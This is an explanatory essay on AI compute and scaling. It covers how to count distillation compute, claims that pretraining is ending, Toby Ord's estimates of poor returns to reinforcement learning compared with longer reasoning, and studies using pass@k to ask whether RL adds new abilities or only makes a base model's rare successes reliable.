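Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* identifies three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to generate the student's training data. Rules based on training compute usually count only the student's training. The European Union's AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, but Epoch AI's own estimates leave it out. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining compute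 budget, not counting the compute used to train GPT-4o.

Suppose training the teacher takes 100 units of compute, generating its outputs takes 1, and training the student takes 10. A developer that already has access to the teacher uses 11 units, while one that has to train the teacher for this purpose uses 111. If ten students share the teacher, and each needs its own outputs, the average is 21 units per student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly finds that, in practice, distillation can beat ordinary training when the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but ordinary training is generally better when a developer would have to train a teacher for just one.

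A follower needs only 11 units to catch up. But if the question is whether the industry could have reached the same ability without large pretraining runs, we also have to count the teacher's 100 units, because the follower would have had nothing to copy without the teacher.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling a leading company's model saves a follower several-fold in compute across a broad range of tasks, but probably less than tenfold. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 billion tokens. Very small students lose more of the teacher's ability, especially on hard problems. R1's student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On the harder AIME, it scored 28.9%, compared with R1's 79.8%. A follower also depends on the leading companies letting it use their best models.

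The hidden compute includes post-training as well as pretraining. R1's students were trained on reasoning that R1 had learned to produce through RL, so they benefited from both stages. The argument is also weaker for the strongest models, which have no better public model to learn from. Their developers may use larger unreleased models as teachers, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth, but outsiders usually can't tell.

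### What Sutskever meant by the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case against relying on pretraining. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence, and he had been one of the most influential advocates of scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* treats this statement as significant because of who made it.

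A month later, he told the NeurIPS research conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. His reason was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared its text to a fossil fuel that developers had used up, and suggested that agents and synthetic data would come next.

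Sutskever's position in November 2025 was broader. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do, so a model can excel at hard tests and still fail at simple work.

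That complaint doesn't favour RL over pretraining. Sutskever repeated reports that companies now put more compute into RL than into pretraining, but he doubted that this was the most productive use of it. He also suspected that RL makes models too narrowly focused, partly because researchers choose training tasks that resemble the tests. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified his view three days after the interview appeared. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

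This clarification resolves much of the apparent disagreement with Nesov. Nesov answers the general claim that scaling has ended by noting that scaling laws describe how loss depends on compute. A lack of chips or text can stop a developer from following the curve without showing that the curve was wrong. This is correct, but Sutskever mostly doubts how useful a further fall in loss would be, which Nesov's point leaves open.

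They also disagree about when the text runs out. Sutskever said in 2024 that it already had. Nesov thought there was still enough for models trained with 2024 levels of compute, but his figures imply a shortage soon after. A mixture-of-experts model that uses one parameter in 32 for each token may need about 240 training tokens per active parameter. With 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, his figure for 2026, it would need 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as having new text, so those datasets could provide the equivalent of up to 200 trillion. With 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the model would need 1,400 trillion, far more than they could supply even with heavy repetition. Nesov doesn't treat this shortage as certain, because most public research had assumed unlimited text and developers may find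 ways for models to learn more from the same amount of it. If they don't, text could run short just as the hardware for much larger pretraining runs arrives.

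## How far reinforcement learning scales, and how much is owed to longer thinking

If pretraining text runs short, developers will depend more on RL and on letting models think for longer. Their effects are hard to separate, because RL teaches a model to write long reasoning and the model scores higher partly because it writes more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, tried to separate them in three analyses in autumn 2025. He concludes that most of the early gain came from longer answers, and that adding RL compute brings poor returns. This matters for cost because a developer pays for training once but for a long answer every time someone asks a question.

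### Splitting one model's improvement

Ord used data collected by Epoch AI to compare Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes Anthropic used to build Sonnet 3.7. He plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths fell close to a straight line, and the older model's score lay slightly below it. Ord counts this gap as the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer answers.

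| Test | Total gain (points) | At equal length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, so each cost about 30 times as much. Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute roughly half the gain to training, partly because Sonnet 3.7 outscored the older model even with thinking switched off. Ord objects that it still wrote about twice as much as the older model in this mode. His own highest figure, 92%, is less certain than it looks because it depends on a straight-line fit, which can't hold indefinitely when scores are capped at 100%. When he fitted an S-shaped curve instead, RL still accounted for the smaller share of the gain.

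The split is more useful for estimating cost than for explaining what caused the gain. A customer who wants the full improvement has to pay for the long answers. But RL made the extra tokens useful, so the gain from longer answers also depends on training, and it would be wrong to conclude that RL contributed only 6 of the 34 points on MATH.

Critics also object that public comparisons mix changes in the base model, the post-training and the test settings. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better base model, RL's share of the gain would be even smaller than Ord estimates, while differences in test settings could raise or lower it. The estimate also rests on one pair of models, from when a developer first added reasoning training, and the gains from later rounds of RL could split differently between training and longer thinking.

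### Why 100 times the thinking equals 10,000 times the RL

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate what further RL would add. Both show accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute.

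The compute axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on either chart means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. It is 30 points for inference and about 16.5 for RL, or roughly half as much. With half the slope, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain, which squares the factor. Making answers about three times as long is worth ten times as much RL, and 100 times as much inference compute is worth 10,000 times as much RL.

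Because of the squaring, small differences in reading the charts have large effects. If scores rise by exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart shows scores rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases across o1 and o3, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same 20% to 80% rise. The true factor for these models on AIME is probably in the thousands, but 10,000 is a rounded figure.

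Ord also checked the rule against the number of tokens that successive models need. After a tenfold increase in RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two other tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed one, and it may also have changed the base model and the training methods. Cursor kept its base model fixed and increased RL twentyfold, gaining the equivalent of 5 to 7 points per tenfold increase on programming tests. This gives no sign of better returns, although points on different tests aren't directly comparable.

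Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. He cites two earlier estimates that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and squaring 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL compute. This figure is much less secure than his comparison of RL with inference, since one of the two estimates comes from programs that play board games. A commenter on Ord's essay expected better training data to narrow the gap, and guessed at an equivalent factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

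Even the lower figures would be expensive now that RL is no longer a small share of training. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly the whole cost by a million. For xAI's Grok 4, which used 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this increase would require replacing each GPU with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. He thought developers might get one or two more jumps in reasoning from 10 or 100 times as much RL, and would then have to rely mainly on longer thinking.

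Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. For tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more thinking often seems to use compute more efficiently than more RL. RL also lets models do new tasks, but largely by teaching them to use longer outputs. Epoch AI doubts that a few points on OpenAI's charts can establish the returns to RL in general. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was so cheap, and better methods and training tasks have probably raised the returns since.

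Epoch AI also argues that long answers don't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Across tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

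One reason for the fall in cost is distillation, which uses a strong model's long answers to train a cheaper one. Some of the cost of long thinking then becomes a one-off training cost. But Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one. Anyone who needs the newest abilities also has to pay for long answers until a cheaper model catches up.

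### How much a model learns from pass or fail

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a theoretical reason for RL's inefficiency by comparing how much information pretraining and RL give the model. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Well into pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned.

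In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for an entire attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half, and is about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1%. Because an attempt yields at most one bit, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens at most 0.000001. Ord thinks million-token attempts are realistic for the hardest tasks, because the evaluation group METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output.

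Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either source. Developers can also give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit. Much of the information in web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Ord suspects that RL's shortage of information limits breadth more than depth. A model could become very good at the tasks it is trained on while gaining little elsewhere, so new models would surprise their developers with fewer untrained abilities than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

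*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL works because rewards carry information about what the developer wants, while most next-token predictions have little to do with success at the task and act as noise. This would explain two findings that are hard to account for if only the number of bits matters. RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten training steps, and in practice it works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, even though fine-tuning gives the model something to learn from at every token.

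This explanation is speculative, but it fits both observations and is consistent with part of Ord's argument. If RL supplies only a few bits, it works best when a model needs only a small, precise change, and the essay agrees that RL can't teach a model language from scratch. So one bit of reward may be far more useful than one bit of text when the base model can nearly do a task, but almost useless otherwise.

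The information argument doesn't by itself explain why RL's slope is shallower. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its curve would shift right on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope. The slope is shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Readers raised this problem with Ord, who agreed that longer attempts could be part of the explanation.

Suppose a model's answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute raises them half as much as it would if answer length stayed constant. Answer length grew steadily when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. A developer could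 avoid some of this loss by limiting answer length during training, but that also has a drawback.

### The curve that RL follows

Ord assumes that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle of longer S-shaped curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured such curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They describe the share of attempts that succeed, R, after an amount of RL compute C as

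R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, so a lower value means faster progress. B sets how steep the curve is. In the standard run, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was about 2,500 GPU-hours. With those values, the model has made 79% of its eventual gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

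Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse on the same data. It implied that accuracy would eventually reach 100%, while the real run levelled off near 65%.

However, most of the rise had already happened by the halfway point. The published constants imply that the model had made about 93% of its gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. In a test on a larger model, with a forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, the model had also made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can predict where a run will level off once its gains have started to slow, but weaker evidence that they can predict a long climb from its beginning.

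Khatri and colleagues also looked for changes that raise the ceiling. The larger model in the table is Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Compute for half the gain (C_mid, GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers: 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches: 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
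| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so all three increases are probably real. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, as did changing the formula that turns rewards into updates. But once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient.

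The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. This supports the view that RL depends on what pretraining provides, although the two models differed in design as well as size. The result for longer answers is closer to Ord's concern, because allowing more tokens raised the ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it. A developer that keeps attempts short to save compute during RL may therefore end up with a weaker model.

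Epoch AI cites this study as evidence that better methods can steepen RL's slope, because the combined recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common method that DeepSeek used for R1. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. A steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner, so developers would have to keep raising the ceiling to sustain the faster progress.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

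Early in a run, it is hard to tell whether progress will continue or level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two RL runs on Qwen3 models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. Before the extension, the two fits had often looked almost identical. After it, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. OpenAI's chart and others like it show only the rising part, so we can't tell from them how much further RL will go.

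For the same reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used a straight line for its small chess models instead of trying to estimate their ceilings. Under that fit, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount, as in Ord's analysis. The best share of compute for RL still grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters, because pretraining also had diminishing returns. Poor returns to RL therefore justify moving compute back to pretraining only if extra compute would bring a larger gain there.

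An RL run can also level off because it has no useful problems left. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to study how to divide RL compute among the number of problems in each batch, the number of attempts at each problem and the number of training steps. With more compute, it was better to make more attempts at each problem, up to a limit. In one setting, going beyond 512 attempts per problem, to as many as 2,048, brought no further improvement. Cheng and colleagues expect such a limit whenever the base model and the set of problems stay the same.

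This somewhat supports the commenter who expected better data to improve RL's returns. While RL was cheap, developers could add compute faster than they could build new tasks. Now that compute is the larger expense, it makes more sense to spend money on tasks too. If developers do, RL may achieve more than the slopes from 2024 suggest.

Model size may affect the slope as well. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on mathematics across models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) gives their formula as

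log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C

L is a measure of error, N is the number of parameters and C is RL compute. Both the starting level E and the slope k depend on model size, and larger models used compute and data more efficiently. If this holds at the frontier, a slope measured on one base model won't apply to a much larger one, and pretraining a larger model would also make later RL more productive.

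Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026) varied the size of networks that learned two video games from scratch. The best size grew with roughly the 0.44th power of training compute, so with a hundred times as much compute, the best network was about seven times larger. Formulas fitted to small runs gave good predictions for runs with 10 to 100 times as much compute. But in one game the best size did not grow steadily, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has a scaling law of this kind.

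The choice of measure also mattered, because average reward was hard to extrapolate, whereas a rating based on how often one trained network outscored another rose steadily with compute. Ord's comparison avoids part of this problem because both slopes come from the same test, so rescaling the scores would affect both in the same way. The ratio could still differ for work unlike competition mathematics, and Ord knows of no RL training curves that OpenAI has published for other tests.

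## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones

Scores level off during RL runs, and in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues a larger model levelled off at a higher score. One explanation is that RL adds no new abilities and may only make the base model's occasional solutions common. In that case, once RL has made every rare success reliable, only a better base model can bring further progress. If RL can also teach a model to solve problems that its base model never solves, a developer can keep improving the same base model for much longer.

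### Measuring rare successes

To choose between these accounts, researchers need a measure that picks up rare successes. They mostly use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%.

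Suppose a test has 100 such problems, and RL produces a model that always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the RL model scores 70% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the RL model still scores 70%, but the base model scores 99%. The base model overtakes the RL model at about 60 attempts. When the scores cross like this, RL has made the model more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others.

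Making only k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one.

### How base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For programming and problems with images, they started with models that had already been fine-tuned. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the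 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the scores in percent.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
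| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly. In a separate test on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its outputs solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

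Even if this conclusion is right, RL could still improve the model a great deal by making the base model's rare successes reliable. With each of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Part of the narrowing may also come from training too long on the same problems. With 128 problems in each step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones.

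*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) takes the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts and retests them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, including some from a test that the training had not covered, but as training continued the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it had solved before. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

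### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also get credit for lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k therefore overstates base models' reasoning ability. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the final answer are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by RL, using another model to judge the reasoning. The RL version scored higher on this measure at every k up to 1,024.

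They also explain how RL can improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. On average, the reward for correct reasoning is (1 − p)(α − β) above this, and the reward for faulty reasoning is p(α − β) below it. As long as α is larger than β, training makes correct reasoning more common. But if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce, so the argument is compatible with the base model limiting what RL can achieve.

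Guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues hand-checked solutions to the school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. A similar check on AIME found valid reasoning for 5 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. CoT-Pass@K has its own bias, because it counts incomplete reasoning as wrong, and a base model may skip steps that the RL-trained model has learned to write out.

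### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in May 2025, is the best-known attempt to show that it can. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one field, such as mathematics. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its reasoning kept improving over thousands of RL steps, according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026). To stop the model from settling too early on a few solutions, they penalised it for moving away from a reference copy, which they updated periodically.

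Liu's team reported large gains on puzzles that the starting model did badly on, and concluded that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash*, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the ProRL researchers, including Liu, also worked on this study. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model succeeded on 96% of first attempts and the starting model on 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

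Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model had never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. ProRL therefore did extend the range of problems the model could solve, as Liu's team had reported. But it also failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved, more than three times as many as it gained.

*BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL stopped improving at about 3,000 steps. From there, training with 512 attempts per problem raised the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.85, while continuing with 16 raised it only to 62.02. The difference is small, but it suggests that the plateau depended partly on ProRL's training setup.

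Wu and colleagues also compared RL with fine-tuning on worked solutions, using the same starting model and dataset. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning matched or raised the starting model's coverage on all six mathematics tests, while RL lowered it on four. On Minerva, RL had higher accuracy with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning had higher coverage with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). This fits the earlier finding on distillation, since a model can learn a method from worked solutions even if it would almost never have produced that method on its own.

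### When a rare success counts as an ability

These comparisons can't prove that an ability was absent. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts still has an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so in a strict sense no solution is new to it. They therefore ask whether a correct solution is likely enough to appear in a realistic number of attempts.

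This makes the dispute partly one of degree. If RL raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, it has arguably only brought out an existing ability. But the original model would have had about a 0.03% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts, so nobody could have used that ability before RL. For a developer deciding what to fund, that is as good as a new ability. Raising a success rate from 2% to 50% is different, because repeated attempts and a good checker could already have produced the answer.

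Studies of models' internals give some support to both accounts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found a stable core of reasoning features (recognisable patterns of internal activity) that existed in the base model and that RL strengthened. Another 13 features were absent early in RL and appeared later. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which outputs a model produces, but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. RL may mostly bring out existing abilities and occasionally teach new ones.

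### What the base model has to contain

Outsiders rarely know what text a released model was pretrained on, so they can't tell whether a solution is new to it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models from scratch. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used models with 100 million parameters and artificial word problems whose difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

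On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, just as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary mathematics tests. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, did raise pass@128, both on problems of that difficulty and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. RL on problems that were much too hard didn't have the same effect, which fits the earlier point that RL needs some initial successes.

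Zhang and colleagues argue that differences in pretraining coverage explain the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues tested fields that pretraining already covers well, so there was little left for RL to add. Studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely touched. The explanation is persuasive for the small models, where the researchers controlled all the training text. For the larger models it remains a hypothesis, because only their developers can check what pretraining covered.

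A second experiment tested how much the base model must already know. The models learned problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only the simplest two-operation problems in another. RL could carry the skill over to the second setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. The base model needed enough exposure to simple problems in the new setting, but it didn't need examples of the hard ones.

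RL may not teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain calculations, with each result feeding into the next. RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five calculations if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. When the fine-tuning data contained no chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation by itself. Training on combined problems also seems to help on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into harder ones for RL and reports higher pass@k at every model size tested.

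A developer doesn't necessarily have to repeat pretraining to add an ability that a base model lacks. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it structured solutions to 20 of them, and applied RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Preparing so few examples costs very little, but the solutions came from a teacher, so part of the new ability came from outside the model.

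Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On those problems, a lot of mid-training followed by a little RL gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. On harder problems, spending most of the compute on RL worked better. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the effect of RL depended on the length of the run. In one model with 1 billion parameters, RL after fine-tuning raised pass@16 on mathematics from 36% to 49%. But pass@16 fell sharply after more than four passes through the same 100,000 RL examples, even though the share of correct attempts kept rising among the problems the model still solved at least once.

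The early rise doesn't prove that the model learned anything new, because 16 attempts are too few to reveal rare successes. Raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 10% raises its pass@16 from 28% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. The later fall is stronger evidence for narrowing, and it matches the effect of repeated training problems in the larger models.

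### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

RL normally comes last, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the fine-tuning before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of this size, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, though some runs on such early copies failed to improve. For copies trained on about 10 billion tokens or more, RL alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by RL.

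The method had less success on the harder problems in MATH. To improve on this, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters. It started with a better score, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the smaller model. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining, the gain from RL was much larger. This supports the view that RL depends on pretraining, but here the content of the pretraining text mattered more than the number of parameters.

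RL applied directly to the saved copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that fine-tuning, rather than RL, causes the narrowing other researchers had seen. They argue that fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL can only refine them.

This is probably not the whole explanation. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had gone straight from pretraining to RL but still fell behind their base models. In many of those comparisons the curves crossed only after 32 attempts, so Bansal and colleagues may have stopped counting too early to see a crossing. Heavy pretraining on mathematics might also have the same effect as fine-tuning, because it shows the model many worked solutions.

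Other researchers are trying to build RL into pretraining. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that have a model write reasoning before it predicts the next token, or that reward reasoning by how well it fits the next sentence in the training text. Their own method combines an RL update with an update from worked solutions at every step. It gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but lower pass@1 than RL or fine-tuning alone. It also preserved the model's scores on six tests outside mathematics, which fine-tuning lowered. Because the method starts from pretrained models, the results don't show that RL could replace that earlier pretraining.

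### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with between 100 million and 32 billion parameters, and many RL runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The exact figures, such as the 1% of pretraining data needed for a new setting, probably won't hold for frontier models. RL's dependence on what the base model knows is more likely to carry over, since it appears in both artificial tasks and ordinary mathematics. Frontier base models have also seen far more text, so they should have more of the basic skills that RL can combine.

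The narrowing may be less of a problem in larger models. Wu and colleagues compared results on about 2,950 questions. After training, two models with 14 billion parameters could solve 8 and 16 questions they couldn't solve before, and each could no longer solve 23 others. These gains and losses are much smaller than those of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the models also differed in training, and the larger ones could already solve most of the questions, which left less room for gains.

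Frontier developers also train on different tasks. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might discover more if they could act over many steps and learn from the results, instead of answering once and receiving a score. Cursor trains its programming models in roughly this way. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes RL on a base model with 1.04 trillion total parameters. The model's average performance and its best result from several attempts both improved throughout the run, and Cursor concludes that RL also increased the range of correct solutions the model could reach.

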